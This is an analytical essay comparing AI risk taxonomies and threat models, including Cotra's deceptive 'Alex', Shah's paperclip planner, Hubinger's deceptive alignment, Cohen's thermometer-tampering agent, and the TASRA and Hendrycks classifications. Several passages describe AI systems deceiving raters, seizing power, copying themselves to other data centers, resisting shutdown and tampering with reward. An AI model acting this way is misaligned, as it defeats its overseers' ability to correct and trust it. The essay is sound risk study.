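Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is the most general of the eight. It argues that people will have strong incentives to build highly capable systems that make plans and understand how power would help them, but that building such systems so they don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Some of those will seek power and may eventually disempower nearly everyone for good. Carlsmith divides the argument into six claims, each conditional on the ones before it, and multiplies their probabilities to get a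 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. The figure is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the claims is false.

*Threat Model Literature Review* favors Carlsmith's structure of separate claims because it lets people find the exact claim they disagree about. The review also suggests that this structure may lower the total probability, since people rarely assign any claim a probability near 100 percent. Six claims at 90 percent each multiply to only 53 percent. The review's larger criticism is that Carlsmith doesn't explain how anyone comes to build these systems, which makes it hard to turn the argument into research questions.

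Ajeya Cotra's scenario does explain this. A company in a race trains a single model, "Alex", on a wide variety of tasks using human ratings, with only the most obvious precautions. Alex becomes a creative planner and comes to understand that it is a model in training and how its raters think, so it earns high ratings partly by deceiving them. Later, many copies of Alex do scientific research, human control weakens, and taking power then serves Alex's goals better than obeying does. The reviewers praised Cotra's clear assumptions, her detailed mechanism, and her warning that fixing visible faults with human feedback could make developers overconfident. They found some details unnecessary, such as the release of a huge number of copies at once.

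Richard Ngo describes a similar development in three phases. Models learn to plan toward goals, then pursue misaligned goals deceptively once they understand their own situation, and finally extend those goals beyond what people can supervise. Ngo argues that the goals that carry over best are those that training rewarded in many settings. These might include honesty, but also sounding persuasive or acquiring resources. The reviewers thought Ngo's definition of a goal suited real machine learning systems, but saw no clear reason for the order of the phases. Krakovna had told Ngo that the first two phases seemed to correspond to outer and inner alignment, and that the argument did not depend on the proposed network design.

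Shah's model, which appeared in public for the first time in this review, leaves out nearly all such detail. It treats training as a search through a vast number of possible programs, with frequent feedback on a difficult task. Shah expects such a search to find programs that approximate *consequentialist reasoning*: they consider possible plans, predict the results of each, and choose the plan that does best on some measure. Suppose the measure is the number of paperclips, and the system compares three plans:

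- Printing nonsense forever produces no extra paperclips.
- Ordering paperclips from the designers' bank account produces about a million before they notice and switch the system off.
- Obeying people while secretly looking for a way to hack other data centers, copying itself there and preventing people from shutting it down produces an astronomical number.

The system chooses the last plan, and would do the same for almost any goal that more resources would help with. The reviewers thought this argument would still hold if AI technology changed. But the dangerous plan is much more complicated than the other two, so a system may be less likely to think of it. The reviewers also wanted more reason to believe that training produces this kind of reasoning.

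Nate Soares and Evan Hubinger emphasize goal misgeneralization. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend to fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, and the methods that kept weaker systems in line stop working. He argues that training tends to find the coherent structure behind effectiveness, but that nothing in this structure determines what the system is effective *for*. The main support is an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, but people did not make this their goal when they came to understand it. The reviewers considered this problem at least as fundamental as power-seeking. They doubted the analogy, though, because evolution was not directed at producing goals that carry over to new situations, and in 2022 they saw little evidence of sudden turns in machine learning. They were also unsure whether the scenario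 involves specification gaming.

Hubinger points out that an aligned model looks the same in training as a *deceptively aligned* one, which behaves well only because that serves its other goals. To compare them, Hubinger imagines a God who wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus already shares God's aims. Martin Luther studies the Bible because he cares about following it. Blaise Pascal doesn't care about following it but behaves well to avoid hell. Hubinger thinks training is most likely to produce models like Pascal, because it is easier to make a model's existing goals long-term than to teach it to care about its designers' goal. The reviewers welcomed the concrete mechanism and the proposed remedy of examining models early in training, before deception can develop, but objected that the argument assumes a model is already highly competent by the time it understands its situation.

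The threat model from Cohen and colleagues is the only one the review lists under specification gaming. They consider an agent that is rewarded for keeping a room at a certain temperature and reads its reward from a thermometer. At first it can't tell whether it is rewarded for the temperature or for the number on the thermometer, so it experiments, finds that the number is what counts, and tampers with the thermometer. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would do this with catastrophic results. The reviewers liked that the paper states its assumptions openly, but thought it had no good reason to assume that the agent would aim at reward rather than something else. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen uses the same argument to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 35 percent.

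A reader who compared the same scenarios in 2023 thought that Cohen's belonged under goal misgeneralization, and the team's own test gives this some support. As long as the thermometer is accurate in training, the feedback rewards the right outputs, and the agent's mistake is to care about the number even when the reading is no longer accurate. If the agent tampers during training and earns rewards for it, the feedback is bad and this is specification gaming.

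### The team's consensus model

The eight authors then asked themselves a question much like the one in the 2021 survey: if misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe, what was the most likely way it happened? Their development model was simply more of what companies were already doing. Developers would scale up large models trained on broad data and then refine them with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and further training favors the kind they prefer. Not many more fundamental innovations would be necessary. The risk model went on from there:

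1. Specification gaming and, slightly more, goal misgeneralization make a system misaligned.
2. The system becomes a consequentialist in Shah's sense and seeks power. This might happen mainly during RLHF, because the tasks used there benefit more from planning.
3. Developers don't catch it, because it is deceptively aligned.
4. Important people don't understand the danger, and society responds inadequately to earlier, smaller incidents. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, proves hard.

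Members of the team differed on some details. They thought a scratchpad on which a system could keep notes and plan might speed things up, and developers have since given their leading models something very similar. The team considered Cotra's scenario the closest to its own.

DeepMind concluded that alignment researchers agreed more than their disputes suggested. The ten scenarios therefore represent fewer than ten separate routes to catastrophe. The eight in the top row are largely different accounts of one route, and a dependable way to detect and stop a power-seeking AI would block all eight. Removing one technical cause would do less. The team noted that the five scenarios in the middle column could still happen if only one of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization were eliminated, so perfect feedback alone would not prevent them.

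### Human decisions outside the grid

The team reviewed only popular scenarios in which the main source of risk is technical, and left out those that depend mainly on "poor decisions made by humans in how to use AI". The grid therefore excludes war and misuse, two of the five scenarios in the 2021 survey, as well as most of Yampolskiy's "on purpose" row.

One commenter who pointed out how much this excludes added that deploying an agent that relentlessly maximizes a simple measure is also a very poor decision. Human choices play a large part in the scenarios the grid includes. Cotra assumes that companies race and take few precautions, Carlsmith relies on incentives to deploy, and the consensus model ends with leaders who fail to understand. The reader who compared the scenarios in 2023 found that most assume society fails to put safeguards in place, and that the most commonly cited social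 cause was competitive pressure.

The grid sorts scenarios only by their technical failure and treats human failure as a background condition. That suits a team choosing technical projects, but someone using the grid to decide where to spend money on AI safety in general could overlook human failure, the one factor most of these scenarios have in common.

### Does the catastrophe need an AI that plans to deceive?

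In the comments, a critic was surprised that the team considered a deceptive, power-seeking planner the most likely cause of catastrophe. The critic argued that RLHF already rewards deception, because raters reward whatever looks good to them, so there was no need to assume that a system reasons its way to deception. On this view, Christiano's first story should be more probable because it requires fewer assumptions. Researchers have since proved that RLHF can produce deception when raters see only part of what a system does.

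One of the eight authors, speaking only for themselves, replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which is not useful. They thought a detail was worth adding if the story kept most of its probability and the detail suggested a remedy. They put the odds at roughly 20 to 1 that an existential catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah similarly thought in 2019 that extinction through misaligned AI would almost certainly involve deception.

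The reason for the odds is that AI systems will probably be able to think about deceiving people well before they are powerful enough to ignore human opposition. Suppose a system with harmful goals runs in a data center that people can switch off. If it never considers hiding those goals, it will sooner or later ask people to help with them, and they will stop it. A system that deceives deliberately in some sense knows that its designers wouldn't approve, so researchers could try to get that knowledge out of it, which may be easier than teaching it everything that humans value.

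The critic is right that an extra assumption can't make a story more probable, but the author was comparing catastrophes that involve explicit deception with catastrophes that don't. If misalignment had a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for example, that could consist of a 20 percent chance of one with explicit deception and a 1 percent chance of one without it. The shorter story, that misalignment causes a catastrophe, would still be more probable than the story that adds deception.

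The critic then gave a better objection: people often deceive others by first deceiving themselves, or behave better when watched without deciding to, and training could instill similar habits in an AI. A researcher looking for a plan to deceive in the AI's internal processing would then find none. The author answered by widening the definition to cover any system that at some point computes a reason for preferring the deceptive action. The critic agreed with the general idea, but replied that a good habit of thought often prevents a system from considering the alternatives. By the end, they disagreed more about what researchers should look for than about whether AI would deceive people.

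Another commenter asked whether deception alone could cause an existential catastrophe, since a chatbot that deceives everyone it talks to still has no plan to take over the world. The critic answered that companies will let AI run much of the economy because it is profitable, and that systems that deceive people in ways that gain power will tend to make more money, so competition will favor them whether or not they intend anything. The commenter accepted that specification gaming could then be enough under bad social conditions. In this argument, as in Critch's, the pressure toward power comes from the market, and a scenario built on it would be hard to assign to one row of the grid.

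In a later exchange, *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, one participant agreed that training a model to deceive produces deception, but disputed that a model would develop an inner planner that pretends to be aligned.

### What the authors have said since

In a later assessment of the post, one of its authors still endorsed the categories and the consensus model and reported using them in talks on alignment. The author remained unsure whether deceptive alignment would arise in large language models, because it might require a system to be more goal-directed than these models are. The author also suggested adding another of Soares's scenarios, in which honesty is so entangled with general ability that training can hardly separate deception from useful thinking. This scenario would probably count as specification gaming if no feedback could tell the two apart, but it could also count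 as goal misgeneralization if "don't deceive" is too incoherent a rule to carry over to new situations.

Team members differ on how likely such a catastrophe is. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna named misaligned power-seeking as the central threat and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 15 years at about 10 percent. Shah, who by then led safety and alignment work on general AI at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely. Shah expected to see problems coming and have chances to work on them beforehand. Both views are consistent with the consensus model, which, like the 2021 survey, assumes that a catastrophe occurs.

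## Sorting by accountability and intent

DeepMind's review had treated human decisions as background. Seven months later, *TASRA* ("a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI"), by Critch and Russell (2023), two researchers at CHAI, made those decisions the basis of a framework. It sorted harms by whether one group was accountable for the technology, what that group expected, and what it intended. *Societal-scale* harms are those that affect a whole society, including harms to individuals that are widespread enough.

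The computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested in 2019 that researchers could model humanity and its machines as one human and one machine. He and Critch now wrote that this model was not enough, because harm can also come from interactions between systems, or from people misusing a system that does what its user wants.

### Five questions and six types

The classification covers cases in which AI technology has caused harm on a societal scale. To classify a case, one answers five questions in order and stops at the first "no".

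| Question | Type if the answer is no | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company, army or social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1: Diffusion of responsibility | A "tragedy of the commons" |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2: Bigger than expected | A lab leak; a surprisingly addictive free product |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3: Worse than expected | A popular product that creates problems and partly solves them, but only for its users |
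| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4: Willful indifference | Pollution or misinformation as a side effect of making money |
| Are they mainly state actors? | 5: Criminal weaponization | Terrorism |
| (Yes to all five) | 6: State weaponization | War, civil war, law enforcement |

Critch and Russell illustrate Types 1 to 4 with invented stories. Critch's production web appears again under Type 1, along with a smaller story, "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism". In the second, scientists release a free algorithm that answers questions about people using public information. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people. Posts about the arrests feed back into the algorithm, which then rates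 those people as even more likely to be arrested.

In the Type 2 story, a social media company trains a text generator to write large amounts of hate speech so that it can test its hate speech detector. The generator turns out to be inventive. The collection later leaks, and people around the world who want to stir up hatred start using the text as "scientifically proven insults".

In the Type 3 story, a technology company with a billion users offers an assistant that drafts their emails and privately explains its suggestions. When a friend invites a user to a party, the assistant suggests accepting but arriving late, and advises against mentioning an earlier appointment in case the friend gets jealous. The assistant learns from how often people send its drafts, and anxious users send more of them. Over several years, a large part of the population becomes secretive and easily offended.

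In the Type 4 story, a firm called X-corp automatically tries out variations of its product and keeps those that attract users. The system learns to gain users by getting people to cause each other problems that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the strategy is profitable. An outside audit finds nothing, because nobody can work out what the system is doing and no law requires it to be understandable.

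The email assistant and X-corp's system both learn to create a need for themselves, and the stories differ mainly in what the company knows. A case can therefore move from Type 3 to Type 4 without any change in the technology if the people in charge understand the damage and carry on anyway. This makes sense for judging blame, but it also lets a company stay in the milder category by not looking for damage.

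### Why every case has a place

Critch and Russell borrowed their method from *fault tree analysis*, which safety engineers have used since the early 1960s. The root of a fault tree is the event to avoid, and the branches below it show the conditions under which it could happen. If the branches at every point cover all the possibilities, the endpoints together do too.

A sequence of yes-or-no questions meets this requirement automatically. Let H stand for a societal-scale harm and Q₁ to Q₅ for a "yes" to each question. Then

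H = (H and not Q₁) or (H and Q₁ and not Q₂) or … or (H and Q₁ and Q₂ and Q₃ and Q₄ and Q₅)

The full expression has six mutually exclusive terms, one for each type. The equation holds for any five questions, so it contains no information about AI. Critch and Russell make the same point by imagining a taxonomy that asks only whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would have two exhaustive categories but no value. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

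Their tree is also simpler than engineers' fault trees. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), fault trees contain AND and OR gates, which let analysts find the combinations of failures that are enough to cause an accident and estimate its probability. A hospital loses power if the grid fails *and* its generator doesn't start, and the generator doesn't start if it is broken *or* out of fuel. An engineer can use such a tree to calculate how much a second generator would reduce the risk of an outage. Critch and Russell's tree has no gates. It classifies harms that have already been described and doesn't show how they come about.

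Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, warn that risk taxonomies are rarely comprehensive in practice, and advise companies trying to build AI of human ability to maintain at least two for catastrophic risks. Critch and Russell's tree can still be called exhaustive because it has a place even for disasters nobody has imagined, but it won't help anyone imagine them.

### What the types are useful for

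By their own standard, Critch and Russell's tree is better at suggesting interventions than at revealing risks. In a forum post announcing the paper, also titled *TASRA*, Critch (2023) wrote that many of the ideas would not be new to readers there. He hoped to persuade a wider audience that "logically exhaustive arguments" are a good way to identify risks. But he had already written about the risk that the tree brings out most clearly, harm from many interacting systems, in ARCHES and in his production web story.

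The interventions do differ from type to type:

- **Type 1:** Governments would regulate algorithms much as they regulate food and drugs. Nobody can taste the small amounts of lead in a single meal, so protection depends on someone testing the whole supply. One or more institutions would also monitor how algorithms interact worldwide.
- **Type 2:** Systems would take into account how many copies of them are running. If a chatbot persuades one person to spend lunch in Central Park, that person has a pleasant walk. If a million copies each persuade someone, the park is unbearable.
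- **Type 3:** Developers would measure whether people benefit from a product instead of how much they use it. They could also design systems that are uncertain about what users want and learn it from their behavior.
- **Type 4:** Outside auditors would examine companies, which works only if people can understand the companies' AI systems.
- **Type 5:** Developers would scramble a program's code so that criminals could run it but not remove its safeguards. Methods with rigorous security proofs were still too slow to be practical in 2023.
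- **Type 6:** AI could help states negotiate treaties or share control of powerful systems. Critch and Russell admit that any single attempt to resolve a conflict this way would probably fail.

Some of these measures apply to more than one type. Scrambled code would also hinder states without strong AI laboratories of their own, and an audit could discover an email assistant's bad advice before its makers did. Still, legislators can learn from the list that punishing malicious developers would do nothing about the first three types, which they could not learn from the prime-number taxonomy.

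### The criticism of Yampolskiy's grid

Critch and Russell found Yampolskiy's grid useful but not exhaustive, because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention. If several groups build several systems for different purposes, they may have no common intention.

The 2010 flash crash, which wiped more than a trillion dollars off share values within minutes, supports their point. Nobody caused it on purpose, and it isn't clear that anybody made a mistake, since each trading program may have worked as its owner wanted. The crash doesn't fit the "environment" column either. Yampolskiy puts groups of AIs under "independently", but he defines that column as covering systems that change themselves.

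The criticism is less accurate about whose intention Yampolskiy's grid records, because the "on purpose" column includes saboteurs and hackers, who act against the creators' wishes. The grid assumes that one cause makes a system dangerous, but that cause need not be the system's creators. Critch and Russell's tree, by contrast, has a place for harms with no single author but has trouble with harm done by somebody other than the creators.

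### From the 2020 types to the 2023 types

The new tree closely follows the decision tree in ARCHES, which sorted the ways people might come to deploy AI that makes the Earth unlivable.

| Type in 2020 | Closest type in 2023 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: Uncoordinated development | 1 | The accountable party can be a whole company, army or movement, not just a development team |
| 1b: Unrecognized prepotence | 2 | The creators underestimate any major impact, not only one that humans can't stop |
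| 1c: Unrecognized misalignment | 3 | The creators overlook a substantial risk, not only a threat to human survival |
| 1d: Involuntary deployment | None | Accidental leaks move to Type 2; thefts have no fixed place |
| 1e: Voluntary deployment | 4, 5 and 6 | Indifference and malice become separate types, and malice is divided between criminals and states |

The largest change is in the starting condition. In 2020, Critch and Krueger considered only human extinction. The 2023 taxonomy also includes harms well short of extinction, and none of the stories summarized above would have qualified in 2020. This made the taxonomy relevant to people who worry about unfair hiring or misinformation, problems that Critch and Russell argue weaken humanity's ability to survive as a healthy civilization. However, the types do not indicate severity. Type 1 contains both a cycle of unfair arrests and the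 end of human life in the production web.

There was also a practical reason to separate states from criminals. The 2020 example of malice, "a military or terrorist organization", grouped two actors that call for different responses. The police can arrest terrorists, and developers can try to keep technology from them, but a state with its own laboratories can build the technology itself. The labels are a little too neat, though, because "criminal" covers any non-state group that intends harm, including rebels in a civil war whose cause other countries support.

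Changing the questions also reclassified some careful developers. Suppose a company believes that its new system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, takes every precaution it can think of, and releases the system, which then causes one. In the 2020 tree this would probably be unrecognized misalignment, because the company didn't realize that the system was in fact dangerous. In the 2023 tree it is willful indifference, because the company expected a substantial risk and intended no harm. The company's precautions don't change this, since none of the five questions concerns them. Critch and Russell open their paper with the 2023 statement in which AI executives and scientists ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If a system from one of those executives' companies caused a catastrophe, it would most obviously fall under Type 4, willful indifference.

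An AI that escapes human control, the central fear of the older lists, therefore has no type of its own. It falls under Type 2, 3 or 4 depending on what its makers expected, and could even fall under Type 5 or 6 if they built it as a weapon. Critch and Russell treat systems that deceive people or resist being switched off as examples of how a well-meant product can go wrong.

### A stolen model

Theft is the hardest case for the tree to classify. Critch and Russell mention that someone could adapt delivery-drone software to deliver explosives. Suppose a company writes such software in good faith, and a terrorist group steals it, removes the rules that keep drones away from crowds, and attacks several cities. All five questions are about the creators, so the classification depends on who counts as a creator.

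| Who counts as the creators | Type |
|---|---|
| The company, which expected a modest delivery business | 2 |
| The company, which expected to transform freight transport and saw no danger | 3 |
| The company, which knew of the danger and neglected security to save money | 4 |
| The terrorist group, because it made the version that did the harm | 5 |
| The company and the group together, with neither primarily accountable | 1 |

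If a government had directed the group, the attack could also be Type 6. One attack can thus fall under any of the six types. The tree assigns exactly one type once somebody has decided who the creators are, but the paper doesn't give a rule for deciding that.

Critch and Russell's examples leave unclear who counts as the creator when an AI or its output is stolen or leaked. They discuss AI that "falls into the hands of people looking to cause trouble" under Type 5, including a therapy program whose goal someone alters so that it causes trauma. That suggests the thieves count as creators. But the tree lists lab leaks and the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under Type 2, and in the hate speech story the company counts as the creator even though people with bad intentions spread the leaked text.

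One natural rule would treat whoever makes the harmful change as a creator of the changed system. Under this rule the drone attack is Type 5, and the hate speech leak stays in Type 2 because nobody altered the text. The rule fails if the terrorists add explosives but leave the company's drone software unchanged. They would then not count as creators, and the attack would be classed as the company's miscalculation.

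The paper's summary has a better principle, which is to ask whose actions lead to the risk. By that standard, the terrorists are accountable for the attack whether or not they changed the code. But careless security at the company may also have led to the attack, so somebody would still have to decide which party was *primarily* accountable, the word Critch and Russell use in their first question. This case is easier to classify in Yampolskiy's grid, where theft and hacking go under "on purpose" and the only open question is whether the thieves struck before or after deployment.

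### Category or remainder

Critch and Russell write that Type 1 "serves as a hedge" in case Types 2 to 6 are not exhaustive. It is a remainder category, containing every harm for which no unified group is accountable. Oddly, it would therefore include both the flash crash and Yampolskiy's example of a program received in an extraterrestrial radio signal, if nobody could identify the signal's senders.

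There are still good reasons to treat it as a real category. Most of its likely members share a mechanism, in which each party responds sensibly to the others and the combined result harms everyone. They also share a remedy, which is for somebody to supervise the whole. Critch and Russell draw two comparisons that don't depend on malice or incompetence. One is to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. The other is to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees.

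The boundary is unclear, however, even in Critch and Russell's own stories. In "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism," a group of scientists develops the algorithm. If they count as a unified group, the answer to the first question is yes, and the story belongs under Type 2 or later. In another story, which Critch and Russell put under Type 2, a team releases a free chatbot that advises people about stress. It spreads to more than half of young adults, and whole groups of friends follow its advice to quit their jobs or leave college. In both stories, one team gives away a tool, and the harm comes from how large numbers of people use it.

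The confusion arises because the first question is about who *created* the technology, but the description of Type 1 refers to its "creation or use". Many different people used the pessimistic algorithm, so it is Type 1 if use counts. But counting use would also move the chatbot, and perhaps most harms from widely used products, to Type 1.

The classification also depends on what counts as "the technology." Every trading program in the flash crash had an identifiable owner, so responsibility looks diffuse only if one classifies them together. Someone who classifies them one at a time would find a creator for each and might conclude that every firm's program had a bigger impact than expected. That would be logically valid, but it would suggest that each firm should have been more careful, when the problem was that no firm could see the whole market.

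### How others have used the taxonomy

A month after the paper appeared, Koessler and Schuett described it as an extension of Yampolskiy's scheme that adds diffuse responsibility. They were more critical of fault trees in general, which they thought might be too simplistic for catastrophic AI risks because they treat causes as yes-or-no events in a linear sequence. This objection partly applies to the paper's tree, which allows only one answer for each set of creators, even though expectations come in degrees and members of a company can disagree, as at X-corp.

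For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected risks from published frameworks in a database that has since grown to 1,725 entries from 74 documents. They used *TASRA* as one of four key papers to check their literature search, but to classify the entries by cause they started from Yampolskiy's grid, which they chose because it was simple, comprehensive, clearly defined and often cited. After three rounds of revision, they had three questions: whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. On each question, they classified between 20 and 30 percent of the entries as "Other".

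Slattery and colleagues thus met the same difficulty that Critch and Russell had found in the grid, and they also added a leftover category. But their "Other" option for the cause covers interactions between humans and AI as well as descriptions too vague to classify, and it doesn't single out harms caused by many agents. They attributed every risk from *TASRA* to humans or to AI, because they classified risks by the kind of agent that caused them, not the number. Their classification therefore lacks the distinction that Critch and Russell had added to the grid.

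A second classification in the database sorts risks by the kind of harm and puts the other types in different categories. It lists the lab leaks and addictive products of Type 2 as examples of AI that lacks capability or robustness, although an addictive product may work well. It places the indifferent companies of Type 4 under competition between developers, and the terrorists of Type 5 under weapons and mass harm. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether independent users would classify new risks the same way, and Critch and Russell report no such test of their tree. The example of the stolen drone software suggests users of the tree would often disagree.

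*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) returned to sorting risks by accountability. It holds humans responsible for misuse, AI systems for misalignment, and no single actor for systemic risks, where responsibility is spread across many people and systems. Systemic risks resemble Type 1, but misalignment has no counterpart in Critch and Russell's tree, where a system that pursues its own goals is always something its creators failed to expect, chose to tolerate or built as a weapon. Naming the AI as responsible gives rogue systems their own category again, but it makes it easier to forget the people who decided to build them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* acknowledges that many real risks combine several causes or are hard to classify clearly.

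## Four sources of catastrophic risk

Critch and Russell classify risks by what a technology's creators knew and wanted. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), published the same year, classifies them by where the danger comes from and names four sources. All three authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The paper addresses a general audience and gives each source its own historical examples, fictional story and policy proposals.

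| Source | Meaning | Kind of cause | Specific hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm | Intentional | Bioterrorism; deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents; propaganda, censorship and surveillance; lasting concentration of power |
| AI race | Competition pushes countries and companies to deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it | Environmental/structural | Autonomous weapons; cyberwarfare; automated warfare; neglect of safety for profit; mass unemployment and dependence on AI; evolutionary pressure among AIs |
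| Organizational risks | Accidents arise from the complexity of AI and of the organizations developing it | Accidental | Weak safety culture; leaks and thefts of models; "safety" research that mainly makes AI more capable; suppressed warnings |
| Rogue AIs | People fail to control an AI more intelligent than they are | Internal | Proxy gaming; goal drift; power-seeking; deception |

### Inside the categories

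Malicious use covers both weak actors, of which terrorists are the main example, and powerful ones. In 2022 researchers changed a drug-discovery system so that it rewarded toxic molecules instead of penalizing them, and within six hours it had proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons. By one estimate, 30,000 people are able to create new pathogens, and AI assistants could multiply that number. The powerful actors are governments and companies that use AI to make their control permanent. Dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died, and having an AI run the state would remove that way for them to end.

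Restricting AI to a trusted few makes bioterrorism harder but a permanent dictatorship easier. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and ask for a balance. Their malicious use category also includes people who mean well, such as a research team that publishes a biology model to speed up medicine. A dangerous model can become public even if only the least cautious team publishes. If 20 teams each had an independent 5 percent chance of misjudging the danger and publishing, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

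"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" describes a military AI race in which leaders think that automating their weapons carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, possibly ending in extinction, and that refusing to automate means a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Suppose automation rules out defeat and losing control always leads to extinction. Automating then has the lower expected harm if defeat is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction (0.10 ÷ 0.99). A leader who considers defeat a fifth as bad as extinction would take the risk, and so would an enemy who reasoned the same way.

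The corporate examples are more familiar, such as Ford rushing the Pinto to market in the face of foreign competition, with a fuel tank that could explode in rear-end collisions. The overview also spends one paragraph here on automated AI research, which drives the older story in which one system suddenly outruns everyone. Ten thousand copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human, might make decades of progress in a few months.

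Organizational risks get a separate category because accidents happen even without competition. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the *Challenger* explosion of 1986, when the space race had largely ended, the Chernobyl disaster of the same year, and a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people. Chernobyl, a civilian power plant, is the clearest example of an accident without competition. NASA had no urgent rival in 1986, but its managers were still trying to keep up the pace of launches. The Sverdlovsk leak resulted from poor maintenance and a procedural failure, but the facility belonged to an army engaged in the Cold War.

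### What happened to Yampolskiy's grid

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Yampolskiy's taxonomy for the labels intentional, environmental/structural, accidental and internal. They don't explain how the labels correspond to his taxonomy, but one can match his examples with their hazards.

| Yampolskiy's cell | His examples | Closest place in the four-source overview |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose, before deployment | Malicious software; robot soldiers | Malicious use, but autonomous weapons are under the AI race |
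| On purpose, after deployment | Hackers who take over a system; activists who free a confined AI | Malicious use, but theft of models is under organizational risks |
| By mistake, before deployment | Bugs; goals at odds with human values | Organizational risks for bugs; rogue AIs for wrong goals |
| By mistake, after deployment | Undetected bugs; a question-answering AI that seizes computing power | Organizational risks for bugs; rogue AIs for seizing power |
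| Environment, before deployment | A program from an extraterrestrial signal | None |
| Environment, after deployment | A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory | None |
| Independently, before deployment | A self-improving system that acquires its own goals | Rogue AIs (goal drift) |
| Independently, after deployment | A system that passes every test and then takes over; safe AIs that are dangerous as a group | Rogue AIs (deception); for groups, also the AI race |

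The meaning of "environment" changed most. Yampolskiy used it for miscellaneous cases related to the AI's surroundings, such as flipped bits, which he called highly rare. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for the competition surrounding the people who build AI. Neither of Yampolskiy's examples fits the new category, and nothing in his column resembles a race. Hendrycks and colleagues think that failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

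The overview also broadens "internal", which Yampolskiy used for changes that a system makes to itself. It includes systems that exploit a badly chosen objective, which he would have called a design mistake. Without wrong goals, the accidental category consists mostly of bugs, leaks and bad procedures, and responsibility shifts from the programmer to the organization.

While cleaning up code, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a language model to be helpful and uplifting. The model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped the training before it finished because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions, the researchers were asleep. In the grid, this is a mistake before deployment, but the category of organizational risks also covers the lack of monitoring.

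The overview dropped the division into before and after deployment, which helps people decide when to check a system. The loss is limited, because AI systems that keep learning can acquire new goals at any time.

### From a flat list to four headings

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) had earlier listed eight hazards without grouping them: weaponization, enfeeblement, eroded epistemics (a decline in people's ability to reason well, for instance because of misinformation), badly specified objectives, value lock-in, emergent functionality (unexpected new abilities), deception and power-seeking. It treated competition and safety culture separately, as "systemic factors" that contribute to failures. Hendrycks and Mazeika also warned against looking for a single root cause, because accidents in complex systems involve feedback loops and several causes.

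The 2023 overview promoted both factors to sources and distributed most of the old hazards among the new headings. Four mechanisms went under "rogue AIs":

- *Proxy gaming* is the overview's name for specification gaming. An AI that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game found that it could score more by circling and hitting the same three targets than by finishing the race.
- *Goal drift* is a change in goals over time. People first want money for what it buys and often come to want it for its own sake, and an AI might similarly start to value something that merely tended to accompany its rewards.
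- *Power-seeking* can start from a modest goal. An AI that only has to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off.
- *Deception* may hide the other three. One robot hand learned to hover between a camera and a ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball.

The hazards listed under rogue AIs are mostly parts of one route to catastrophe. Proxy gaming or goal drift gives an AI the wrong goal, power-seeking makes that goal dangerous, and deception keeps people from noticing. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that an unintended goal need not be a problem while people have enough power to prevent harm. Under malicious use, by contrast, bioterrorism doesn't depend on censorship or the release of rogue agents. The layout doesn't show whether the four hazards under a heading are separate routes or parts of one.

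Merging them also hid a distinction that the DeepMind team had made a year earlier. Goal misgeneralization, in which good feedback still produces a wrong goal, has no heading of its own. Goal drift is similar, but it concerns goals that start out right and later change. The merged category is useful for understanding what a rogue AI would be like, but less useful for choosing a training method.

### Safety culture

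*Safety culture* means that everyone in an organization treats safety as an aim of the work instead of a constraint on it. The older lists included little about it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a chief risk officer, an internal audit team that reports to the board, outside testers, and several layers of protection whose weaknesses don't overlap. They also want companies to devote at least 30 percent of their research scientists to safety.

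*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* defines safety research narrowly and requires evidence that a method improves safety relative to general ability. Training chatbots to satisfy users makes them less offensive, but it also makes them more capable, because users prefer cleverer assistants. A company can sincerely report this training as a safety improvement while raising the overall risk.

One anecdote in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" is doubtful. The paper repeats a former launch officer's account that before 1977 the US Air Force set the codes for its nuclear missiles to eight zeros, but the headline of the article it cites reports the Air Force's denial.

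### Evolution among AIs

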